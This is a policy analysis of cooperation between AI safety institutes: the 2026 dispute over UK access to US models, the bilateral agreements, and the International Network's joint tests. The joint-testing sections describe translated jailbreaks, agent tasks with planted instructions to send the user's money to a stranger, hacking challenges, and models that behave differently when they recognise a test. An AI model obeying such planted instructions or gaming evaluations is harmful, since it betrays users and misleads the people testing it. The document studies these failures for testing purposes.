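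The British government neither confirmed nor denied the request publicly. It said that UK AISI "continues to work closely" with the US government and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and officials played down the likely effect. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access for the institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported a second refusal by Anthropic within a month, after the release of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Neither Anthropic nor the British government confirmed it, so the only documented loss of access is to Mythos 5.1.

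### The announcement of 12 October

The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give Britain early access to their models without defying the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Citing the *Telegraph*, Butcher (2026) adds in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the reversal applied to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, by then Britain's minister for AI.

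Narayan made the announcement in a speech in London the next day. He said UK AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. He also said Britain had worked with the US government to "retain" access, a word that implies access had not been lost.

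The only model Narayan named as proof was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico had reported a request to OpenAI and Anthropic, not to Google, so a British test of Gemini does not show that OpenAI or Anthropic had resumed sharing. As for other models, Narayan said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest ones.

The table sorts the main claims by who has stood behind them in public.

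| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to no organisation outside the United States | On the record, from Anthropic and UK AISI |
| UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | On the record, from the Cabinet Office and de Zoete |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for a US review | Unnamed American and British officials |
| A White House request caused the Mythos 5.1 exclusion | A suspicion among unnamed British officials, unconfirmed |
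| The White House withdrew its request | The *Telegraph*'s report; Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to Reuters |
| UK AISI can test the latest models before release | On the record, from Narayan |
| UK AISI has since received Mythos 5.1 | No public evidence |

### Why the 2024 memorandum could not have compelled access

There is no public evidence that either government cited the 2024 memorandum during the dispute. The British government spoke of working closely with Washington, and Narayan spoke of a long-standing relationship built on trust. Officials may have cited the memorandum in private, but it would have given them only a weak argument.

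The memorandum is non-binding, so it gave Britain no legal claim. It also concerns what the two governments' institutes do for each other, while the models belong to companies. Even a binding treaty with the same content would have left Anthropic free to choose its testers, unless American law obliged it to accept British ones. The reported request came from a White House office, whereas a commerce secretary signed the memorandum for the United States. CAISI could have carried out all five activities in the British summary while another part of the government asked companies to keep their models within the United States.

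British law didn't help either. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give UK AISI statutory powers, and the minister replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). A power to demand models might work for products sold in Britain, because the government could make testing a condition of sale, but it would do little for a model that the developer isn't offering there. Britain also has separate memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when an MP asked in March 2026 whether these contained specific, measurable deliverables, Narayan answered that they were meant to support industry cooperation and pointed to the published texts.

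A foreign institute that wants to test an unreleased American model therefore depends on decisions by both the developer and Washington. CAISI also depends on the developer's decision, under what Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes as updated memoranda. Washington's decision has no clear legal form. President Trump's June executive order promised a "voluntary process" for showing models to the government 30 days before a wider release and ruled out a licensing regime, according to the University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. An unnamed US official said that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. But two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their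 lists of early-access partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing models with Britain, while in most other accounts it asked them to. The difference would matter in court, but it probably mattered less to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and had seen in June how quickly the government could take its best models off the market.

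Other countries' institutes have the same problem and less bargaining power, since UK AISI is reportedly the best-funded government body of its kind. The June order applied to all foreigners, and the European Commission objected at the time that such measures should not discriminate against partners. On 24 October the British government announced a further £120 million for UK AISI, The Straits Times reports in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money can pay for better tests, which may make developers more willing to work with the institute, but the institute still needs their consent.

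According to Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026), the government's science advisers warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" with no say over the technology. They suggested exploring a publicly governed British model while keeping access to the best foreign ones. A British model would give researchers and public services a fallback, but UK AISI could not use it to find out what the next Mythos can do.

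### Two readings of the dispute

On a pessimistic reading, the dispute shows that a framework agreement gives no protection once the partners' security interests diverge. Washington apparently saw a dangerous new model as something to review and use at home first, while Britain wanted to know at once what the model could do to British systems. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes how treating a subject as a security threat moves decisions to a smaller group, outside ordinary politics. That fits this dispute, in which a White House cyber office could override the usual practices of testers and companies. The United States also risked little of its reputation, because it broke no promise.

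This reading does not easily explain the case of GPT-6 Astra, which the British government called OpenAI's most powerful model. UK AISI tested it before release, at about the time it lacked access to Mythos 5.1. Diverging interests also do not explain why Washington gave way in October, when the models were no less dangerous than in September. The published summary of the memorandum never promised access to unreleased models, so the case provides little evidence of how a framework that did promise it would have held up.

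A more hopeful reading is that working relations can influence decisions without a legal obligation. The *Telegraph* reported the reversal 17 days after Politico reported the request, and Britain had no treaty or court to turn to. But UK AISI's record gave others a reason to want it back. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, it had tested more than 30 models, and its findings had led developers to change some of them before release. On this reading, in Lipson's terms, *B*, the value of future cooperation, was large enough to offset a negligible *R*.

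But the same relations existed on 1 September and did not prevent the exclusion. If the *Telegraph* is right about the lobbying, a minister had to intervene to end the dispute, and Narayan credited a royal summit. Sustained cooperation is not supposed to depend on political efforts like these. The reports credit ministers and executives with the reversal and attribute no role in it to CAISI.

The lobbying may not have been decisive either. The *Telegraph*'s account is flattering to the minister, and the timing fits other explanations. The Americans may have finished their review and repaired the systems they were worried about, so the request had served its purpose. Or the White House may have been growing more receptive to AI safety measures in general, since its new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. Without a public American account of the decision,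 outsiders cannot tell how much each of these mattered.

The hopeful reading explains the outcome better, provided that it refers to relations between the governments and with the companies. There is little sign that relations between the two institutes' staff settled anything. British testing of American models survived the dispute with a minister's help, but the dispute did not really test the memorandum. The evidence for sustained cooperation would be stronger if UK AISI received the next restricted model on time without anyone in the cabinet having to ask. Narayan did not promise that, and told Bloomberg that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" about how long any outcome will last.

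According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to use Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree an AI safety pact, which would need American approval. This gives him his own reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

UK AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, has become a weaker partner. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its budget of $10 million a year was about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

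## The UK–Canada partnership and the newer bilateral agreements

CAISI's troubles make UK AISI's other partners more important, and Canada is one of the earliest. The British and Canadian governments announced a partnership on 20 May 2024, seven weeks after the UK–US memorandum was signed, and renewed it on 13 October 2026. The original and renewed agreements are both public in full, so anyone can compare the promises made in 2024 with those made in 2026. Both countries have also signed similar agreements with other partners, mostly in 2026.

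### How the two UK–Canada texts differ

The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) is a joint statement by Michelle Donelan and François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister. Some of its promises concerned Canada's AI Safety Institute, which did not launch until November 2024. The two countries renewed the partnership during a visit to London by Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The British version, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), has the same wording.

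| Subject | May 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | "Put measures in place" for exchanges and secondments | "Exploring staff exchanges" |
| Computing | Share resources, including UK AISI's priority access to the UK AI Research Resource | Not mentioned |
| Testing | Create "pathways" for sharing expertise | Regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and methods; "exploring" coordinated evaluations |
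| Research | A programme on "Systemic AI Safety" with the American institute | No joint programme; share lessons on domestic resilience |
| Sensitive information | Not mentioned | Better arrangements, including Five Eyes channels |
| Standards | Regularly exchange information on each side's work | Work together on interoperable standards and pick priorities for international ones |
| Next document | Work toward a memorandum | Not mentioned |

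The promise on staff weakened. In 2024 the governments planned to arrange secondments, in which an employee works temporarily at another organisation, and the UK government advertised "a new secondments initiative" on its summary page. By 2026 they were exploring exchanges, which is all that Britain and the United States had originally promised each other.

The offer of computing time disappeared. It had been the most concrete item in 2024, since it specified a group of publicly funded British supercomputers and whose share of them the Canadians would use. Systemic AI safety, the protection of parts of society where people use AI, such as hospitals and banks, remains only in the promise to share lessons on resilience. Each country would now do that work at home and tell the other about it.

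Information sharing is the part that became firmer. The governments now plan regular exchanges on what the most advanced models can do and how to test them, whereas in 2024 they promised regular exchanges only on standards. They also name the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, as a route for sensitive reports. Its members have exchanged secrets for decades and have cleared staff, secure networks and rules for handling each other's classified documents. The two institutes can presumably use these instead of designing their own confidential channel, which might have taken years. However, many of the academics who do Canada's AI safety research probably lack the clearance to read what arrives. Developers' contracts also limit what UK AISI can send to Ottawa, as they do with Washington.

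Like the 2024 statement, the renewal contains no budget, duration or review date. The governments do not say how often "regular" is.

### What came of the promises of 2024

The AI safety memorandum between the two institutes is the clearest case of something that did not happen. Neither government seems to have published or announced one, and the renewal does not list one among the agreements it builds on. Both governments have announced several such documents with other countries, so the lack of an announcement is fairly strong evidence that none exists. They signed a memorandum with each other in December 2025, but it covered digital government and the digital economy. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure* (2025) adds only that the two countries will continue to collaborate on AI safety through their institutes.

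Another document may have taken the memorandum's place. Prime ministers Mark Carney and Keir Starmer discussed a "partnership agreement" to strengthen the institutes' existing collaboration when they met in June 2025, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. The renewal refers to a Growth and Innovation partnership signed that year, which may be the same agreement or a wider one that includes it. The governments had promised only to work toward a memorandum, so they may have kept that promise without completing one.

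The record on secondments is less clear, with no public trace of anyone moving between the institutes under the partnership. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that helps the minister answer questions in parliament, describes the Canadian institute's work up to November 2025 in some detail and mentions no British secondment. Such notes are meant to show what the institute has achieved, so the omission is some evidence that there had been none. The 2026 wording is stronger evidence, because two governments with a working exchange scheme would hardly promise to explore one. A standing scheme therefore almost certainly did not exist by October 2026, though one or two people could have spent a few months at the other institute without either government mentioning it.

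There is no public record of the Canadian institute using UK AISI's computing time. UK AISI had offered to share its access for joint research, so the Canadians could use it only if the institutes had a joint project that needed it. Any shared computing time may have come under a separate UK–Canada computing partnership, which DIGIT reported. Supercomputer operators rarely publicise individual users, so the lack of a record does not show that the offer went unused.

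The systemic safety programme went ahead, but as a British one. Donelan announced it two days after the partnership, with up to £8.5 million for research grants. Champagne provided a supportive quotation, and UK AISI was to "aim to collaborate" with other institutes, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*. UK AISI and two British funding bodies organised the first £4 million in funding, which became available in October 2024. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* mentions neither the Canadian institute nor the American one. Applicants had to be in Britain, though they could bring in foreign partners. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* later announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 each. Canada's institute had no visible part in the call for applications,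 possibly because it opened a month later.

The best-documented result of the partnership is a Canadian contribution to UK AISI's Alignment Project, which the 2024 statement did not mention. On 30 July 2025 Solomon announced that Canada's institute would give the project C$1 million (Government of Canada, 2025). The project funds research on alignment, meaning how to make advanced AI systems behave reliably and as people intend. It offers grants of up to C$1.8 million, computing time and access to private investment. Canada's contribution was small compared with the project's initial C$29 million, but it was about 2% of the Canadian institute's five-year budget of C$50 million. Some of the money may have returned to Canada. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026), an article on a website for grant-seekers, lists LawZero, a research organisation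 in Montreal, among the first recipients.

The structure of Canada's institute helps explain why funding was easier to arrange than staff exchanges. According to the briefing note, the institute's own office handles policy and international relations. Academics do much of the research with grants from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which also passed on the C$1 million, and the National Research Council runs the government's own projects. UK AISI employs its testers directly. An exchange between the two would often mean borrowing someone from a Canadian university or another agency, which would also have to agree. Contributing to a research fund needed little more than an agreement and a payment.

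### The newer agreements

Singapore made two agreements in November 2024. The first, a memorandum with Britain, covers research, standards, information sharing and the joint development of tests (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance*, 2024). The second, an "administrative arrangement" with the European Commission, followed two weeks later. Its stated plans went further because they also included joint testing of general-purpose models (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety*, 2024).

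Four more agreements followed in 2026. Only two are public in full: the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) and the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Both sides have published official summaries of the UK–Australia memorandum, including the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Canada announced its memorandum with South Korea in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding to advance AI* (2026).

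In the table, a dash means that the official summaries do not mention the item, and "none" means that the full text contains no such item.

| Agreement and partners | Typical verbs | Meetings | Budget | Duration | Review date | Implementing arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore–UK, 6 November 2024: the two institutes | "Will strengthen" | – | – | – | – | "Frameworks" for information sharing and intellectual property |
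| Singapore–EU, 20 November 2024: Singapore's regulator and institute, the EU AI Office and its parent department | "Will establish" | – | – | – | – | – |
| Australia–Canada, March 2026: two industry departments, for their institutes | "May include"; "will" for procedure | None | None; each side pays its own costs | Open-ended, with six months' notice to leave | None | Joint work plan within 180 days; others optional |
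| UK–Australia, 25 May 2026: the two institutes | "Will work together", "aim to" | – | – | – | – | – |
| Canada–Korea, 8 July 2026: the two institutes | "Will exchange", "will explore" | "Regular consultations" | – | – | – | – |
| UK–Norway, 12 November 2026: two governments, with UK AISI and AI Norway | "Committed to explore" | Ministers in "regular contact" | None; subject to "available resources" | None | None | None; two ministries coordinate |

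The unpublished memoranda, marked with dashes, may contain deadlines that their announcements omitted. *Australia and Canada partner on safe and trustworthy AI*, the announcement by Australian ministers Ayres and Charlton, describes joint research and exchanges of talent but mentions no deadlines. The memorandum itself requires each side to name the officials in charge within 30 days and both sides to write a joint work plan within 180 days. Similar clauses are particularly likely in the memorandum between Canada and Korea, because the Canadian press release repeats parts of the Australian text almost exactly, including a promise to exchange information on "AI technologies, risks, methodologies, tools and evaluations".

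The Australia–Canada memorandum is the most useful of these documents for understanding how such an agreement might operate. Besides the deadlines, it has a basic confidentiality rule. A partner that receives information treats it as confidential and tries to give reasonable notice before passing it on, unless the information was already public or the partner obtained it independently. The two sides coordinate before publishing anything about their joint work, and they settle disputes by talking, never in a court or through a third party. By the criteria in *The Concept of Legalization*, the memorandum is very low on obligation and delegation but fairly high on precision, at least about procedure.

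The partners cannot use the memorandum to share classified information, although both belong to the Five Eyes, so they would need another channel to share a classified finding about a biological weapon. They expect no new spending from each other. They leave intellectual property to separate contracts and the substance of the research to the work plan. If the memorandum took effect no later than its publication on 5 March 2026, the plan was due by about 1 September. Neither government seems to have published a plan, but the memorandum does not require them to.

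The UK–Australia memorandum probably provides for less staff exchange than some accounts imply. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* describes the agreement as "providing for staff exchanges". The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, says only that it will "open the door" to them, and the Australian overview doesn't mention them. Australia was still setting up its institute on the day of the signing, so it likely had few testers to send.

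Norway's agreement is the loosest. AI safety is one of six areas that the ministers "committed to explore", alongside computing infrastructure, defence, international rules, research policy and other new technologies. UK AISI's partner is AI Norway, a national body with a much broader job than testing the most advanced models. The two are to share good practice on security and evaluation, as well as knowledge of models' capabilities and risks. The ministers made all of this subject to available resources, so probably no level of activity, however low, would break the agreement.

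### What the repeated wording means

Most of these agreements repeat earlier promises because officials copy each other's drafts, not because governments failed to keep the promises the first time. The Korean announcement, for example, reuses Canadian phrases. Singapore and the EU expressed the hope of "enhancing economic and technological advancement" in 2024, and Australia and Canada repeated it in nearly the same words in 2026. A lawyer who finds an approved sentence has little reason to write a new one, especially if it has already passed review in another ministry. Similar wording in agreements between different pairs of countries is therefore very weak evidence of whether anyone is doing the work.

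Repetition by the same two partners is more informative. Singapore and the EU returned to their arrangement in December 2025, a year after they made it. They "reaffirmed the willingness to implement" it and intended to "continue exploring exchanges" on evaluating language models, according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Joint Statement of the Second Meeting of the European Union* (2025). They would probably have mentioned a bilateral joint test if they had completed one. But both belong to the Network, whose joint tests may have made a separate bilateral exercise seem unnecessary. The council that issued the statement was meeting for only the second time in almost three years, so having a standing body does not guarantee frequent contact.

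A more favourable view is that the agreements record cooperation spreading to countries that previously had nobody to do the work. Six of the agreements in this section date from between March and November 2026, counting the UK–Canada renewal and a memorandum between Australia, Canada and India. The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI, but it sets up a working group whose subjects include AI risks, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Other countries also wanted British help. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that after UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute. The September dispute over Mythos 5.1 can only have strengthened the case for working with partners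 other than Washington.

On this view, it makes sense for agreements to start with vague verbs. Australia could not say in May how many testers it would exchange because it was still hiring them. The UK–Canada wording on secondments may have weakened for a similar reason. In 2024 ministers made promises for a Canadian institute that had no staff, and by 2026 its managers knew what staff they could spare.

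But signing takes so little effort that a growing number of agreements doesn't show that the institutes have time for the work. Each new partner also needs time from the same few specialists, and partners who come to UK AISI mainly to learn are the easiest to put off.

Britain and Canada are the only pair here with a long enough record to test the favourable view, and the results are mixed. If cooperation had deepened steadily, the second text should have been more specific than the first. It is more specific about sensitive information and standards, and the C$1 million shows that Canada was willing to pay for joint work. But the commitments on staff and computing, which would have put people from both institutes on the same project, are less specific or missing. Most likely, the partnership continued through research funding, shared membership of the Network and contacts between officials,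 while the plans for closer daily work lapsed. That is some real cooperation, but much less than the ministers described in 2024.

The agreements with Australia, Korea and Norway are too recent to judge in the same way. The published texts set deadlines only for naming officials and for the Australia–Canada work plan, so the plan should give an early sign of whether the newer partners do better. A parliamentary question in Ottawa or Canberra would be enough to find out whether the plan exists.

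## The International Network of AI safety institutes

Most of the institutes that sign bilateral agreements also belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of ten that governments launched in November 2024. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network has published three joint tests of AI models, one more than Britain and the United States have published together. All three date from its first eight months. Since then its members have met regularly and written guidance, but they do not seem to have run another joint test.

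### From the Seoul statement to ten members

The leaders of ten countries and the European Union proposed the Network at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the day after Britain and Canada announced their partnership. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) expressed a "shared ambition" to develop a network and listed steps the leaders "may" take towards common scientific understanding. These included sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks "as appropriate", monitoring harms and safety incidents, creating evaluations and data sets together, and setting up shared technical resources. The leaders also intended to report progress, but set no deadline and named nobody to report to.

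Nine of the eleven signatories are members today: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya, which did not sign the statement, is the tenth member. Germany and Italy signed but have no seats. The EU's AI Office presumably represents them, though France has its own seat.

At the launch in San Francisco, participants announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content such as impersonations and fraud, according to MeriTalk. About a third was to come from the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration closed the following year, so some of the money may never have reached researchers. The Network still published a research agenda on AI-generated content in July 2025. Australia and Canada led the writing.

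The early meetings were timed around political events, with one in Paris in February 2025 at the time of the French AI summit. After that the Network mostly met alongside machine-learning conferences, in Vancouver in July 2025, San Diego that December and Seoul in July 2026. Members also planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026. Meeting alongside conferences is a good sign for sustained cooperation, because the conferences take place every year regardless of political interest.

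The members that attended a Network meeting were not always the ones that had done the work presented there. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists the United States among those present in Vancouver, where the Network presented a joint test that the United States had not taken part in. The list does not include Kenya, which had written some of the test's tasks.

### The pilot and the language exercise

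For the pilot, published at the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had already published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the institutes needed no special access. They tested the model for academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucinations, which are claims unsupported by the text a model was given. According to NIST, the pilot was meant to explore questions of method rather than to find new risks.

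The next two exercises were larger. The table includes only the members that ran models themselves, since others translated, graded or analysed.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Four unnamed models, three of them open |
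| Main material | Three public benchmarks, one in 14 languages | About 700 prompts in up to ten languages | 156 tasks in nine languages; 119 hacking challenges |
| Members that ran models | The three leaders | The three leaders and Australia | The two leaders, Australia, the EU, France and South Korea |
| Main result | English far ahead of Yoruba and Swahili | Acceptable answers: 85.1% and 73.7% on average | Safe behaviour on the 156 tasks: about 46% and 23% on average |

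Members presented the language exercise in Paris and published a full report that June. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The institutes translated jailbreaks and prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Singapore's institute ran them on both models with Moonshot, its open-source testing software, and a third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Speakers of each language then graded the same answers, following Singapore's guide, and their grades took precedence over the third model's.

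Safeguards were usually weaker in other languages than in English, though by no more than about 10 to 15 percentage points. Jailbreaks were the main weakness. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the two models handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages.

The more useful results concerned disagreement between graders. The machine judge and the human graders differed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. The disputed answers most often opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One model, asked whether a lock of a named person's hair would work for a DNA test, mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The machine judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human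 grader rejected it.

Some disagreements came from differences between countries' laws. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The prompt had been translated literally and not adapted to Canadian law.

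The design made it hard to compare the institutes. Kenya graded Kiswahili and France graded French, so a difference between those languages could reflect stricter grading as well as weaker safeguards. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the models' answers, so grading could explain some of the rest. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own computing set-ups, but the report's main findings do not include a comparison with Singapore's results.

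### What the agent exercise showed about conflicting results

The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents in two separate strands. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cyber-attacks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

In Singapore's strand, some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap. An agent might open a file and find a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or it might have to email someone when the address book listed two people with that name. The tools were simulated.

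One model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other between 14% and 35%. These rates are lower than in the language exercise, but not every failure was dangerous. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using its tools incorrectly, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution.

Machine judges were worse at grading agents than conversations. Two judges graded every task. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. They were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than the humans.

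Learning from the earlier round, the institutes used two judges instead of one and kept the judges' verdicts off the graders' main worksheet, because participants had complained that seeing the verdicts first might sway the graders. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grading of the English answers. France noticed that the judges had to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew, and wrote a simpler prompt. These corrections suggest that the institutes were putting the testing method to real use.

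Britain's strand came closest to explaining why two competent institutes get different results. UK AISI, Australia's institute and the EU AI Office started with the same two models, the same two sets of hacking challenges and the same settings, and checked that their set-ups were consistent. Each then changed one setting at a time. Britain and the United States had not done this in late 2024, when they ran different tasks and got opposite cyber-security results.

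- **Choice of challenges.** This had the largest effect. Both models did far worse on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level challenges, than on the 79 in Intercode.
- **Temperature.** This setting controls how random a model's output is. Raising it clearly hurt one model and made no difference to the other, so two institutes with different settings could disagree about how far apart the models are.
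- **Length of the attempt.** Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), hardly helped. One model hit the lower limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly going round in circles.
- **Number of attempts.** One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode challenges on some tries and failed them on others. Uncertainty fell over the first five tries and then levelled off.
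- **Instructions and tools.** Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect.

Because results vary between attempts, two institutes that each try a challenge once will often disagree by chance. Chance and different tasks could therefore explain much of the disagreement between the UK and US institutes in 2024, although the Network tested different models. The findings are also specific to the test. In Singapore's strand, for example, South Korea varied the temperature and found no significant effect on safety.

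### Who did the testing, and why it matters that it stopped

Singapore and Britain led all three exercises and ran models in each. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) coded every member's published role and found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise. Kenya's role grew from grading Kiswahili answers in the language exercise to writing ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran those tasks and set the rules for scoring them.

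Adan and colleagues argue that members in Kenya's position take part without gaining the means to repeat a test or choose the next one. They acknowledge that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have preferred to specialise, and that reports tend to describe the leaders' work more fully. Whatever the cause, relying on Singapore and Britain to lead is a practical weakness for the Network's durability. Few other members have led an exercise, and two have no documented experience of running one, so few experienced members could step in if Singapore and Britain were busy.

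The American role shrank early. The United States helped lead the pilot, gave only some input on the cyber-security part of the language exercise, and was absent from the agent exercise a few months later. The other members still used a version of Cybench that came from CAISI, the American institute.

Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise published by October 2026, fifteen months after the third. The papers by Vij and by Seah appeared in January 2026 but report work done in 2025. The Network published all three earlier exercises, so the lack of a fourth publication is fairly strong evidence that no fourth exercise took place.

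### The guidance of July 2026

After San Diego, the members turned from joint tests to written guidance, with Britain coordinating. Their February 2026 paper, the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, lists eight points of agreement. Some are hard to disagree with, such as "Evaluations should be done for a reason". Others are more demanding recommendations to report uncertainty, describe each evaluation separately, make the work repeatable and consider different languages and cultures.

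The paper also lists five questions that the members and companies had not settled:

- whether an evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm
- what to prioritise when money and staff are short
- which information to share and which to withhold
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them

In April the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised that best practice on evaluating models would be ready for the institutes' July meeting, Reuters reported. Unlike most commitments in the bilateral agreements, this one had a date, and the members met it. They completed the document around the time of the Seoul meeting, and Australia published it on 24 July.

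*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends a procedure for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test models for governments and businesses. It covers automated evaluations, in which software or another model scores the results, and assumes that the evaluator is using an existing test.

1. Decide why the evaluation is necessary and define exactly what it should measure.
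2. Survey the existing tests and inspect some of their questions. Reject a test that is too easy to separate the best models, and consider whether the models may have seen the answers in training.
3. Split the questions into separate groups for exploring, tuning and final scoring.
4. Adjust the instructions and settings until the model performs at the level the evaluation is meant to measure, and record every change.
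5. Run small trials before the full test, repeat each question, and check any machine judge against human graders.
6. Keep full logs, read some of them, and report uncertainty along with the scores.

The split between questions matters because evaluators can accidentally fit their instructions to the test. Suppose an evaluator has 200 chemistry questions. Under the Network's rule of thumb, it might use 4 to try out the model, 150 to improve the instructions, and the other 46 only for the final score. If it tuned the instructions and scored the model on the same 200, it could not tell whether a high score came from a capable model or from instructions that happened to suit those questions.

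Evaluators should also check for misleading results, which can occur when a model searches for the answers online, when it behaves differently because it has recognised a test, or when a hosting company serves a degraded version of the model. Several recommendations match lessons from the joint exercises, especially those on repeated runs, recorded settings and unreliable judges. The exercises were therefore of some use beyond the scores they produced.

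The document builds on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft guide to automated benchmark tests. It takes its three design principles (comparability between models, similarity to real use and control of costs) from that guide and refers readers to it for more detail on almost every step. The Network's contribution is a shorter text for outside evaluators, with more on drawing out a model's abilities, called "performance optimisation" in the American guide. The links lead to the initial public draft, so the guidance that the Network's document relies on could still change.

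The United States had considerable influence over the result, even though it had skipped the last joint test. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) wrote that the early consensus there reflected many of CAISI's efforts. Britain and Singapore also had influence, since the recommended testing software is Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The document also cites a joint paper by UK AISI and CAISI on analysing logs, which suggests the two were still working together.

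The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises papers in which individual members addressed some of the open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems in realistic conditions. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about dangerous material such as weapons-related data sets and new jailbreaks. France's institute advised evaluators with few resources to ask which decision a test could change, and to start with a lightweight test. Each paper carries one institute's name, so none is a position agreed by all ten members.

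### Agreeing on methods and sharing results

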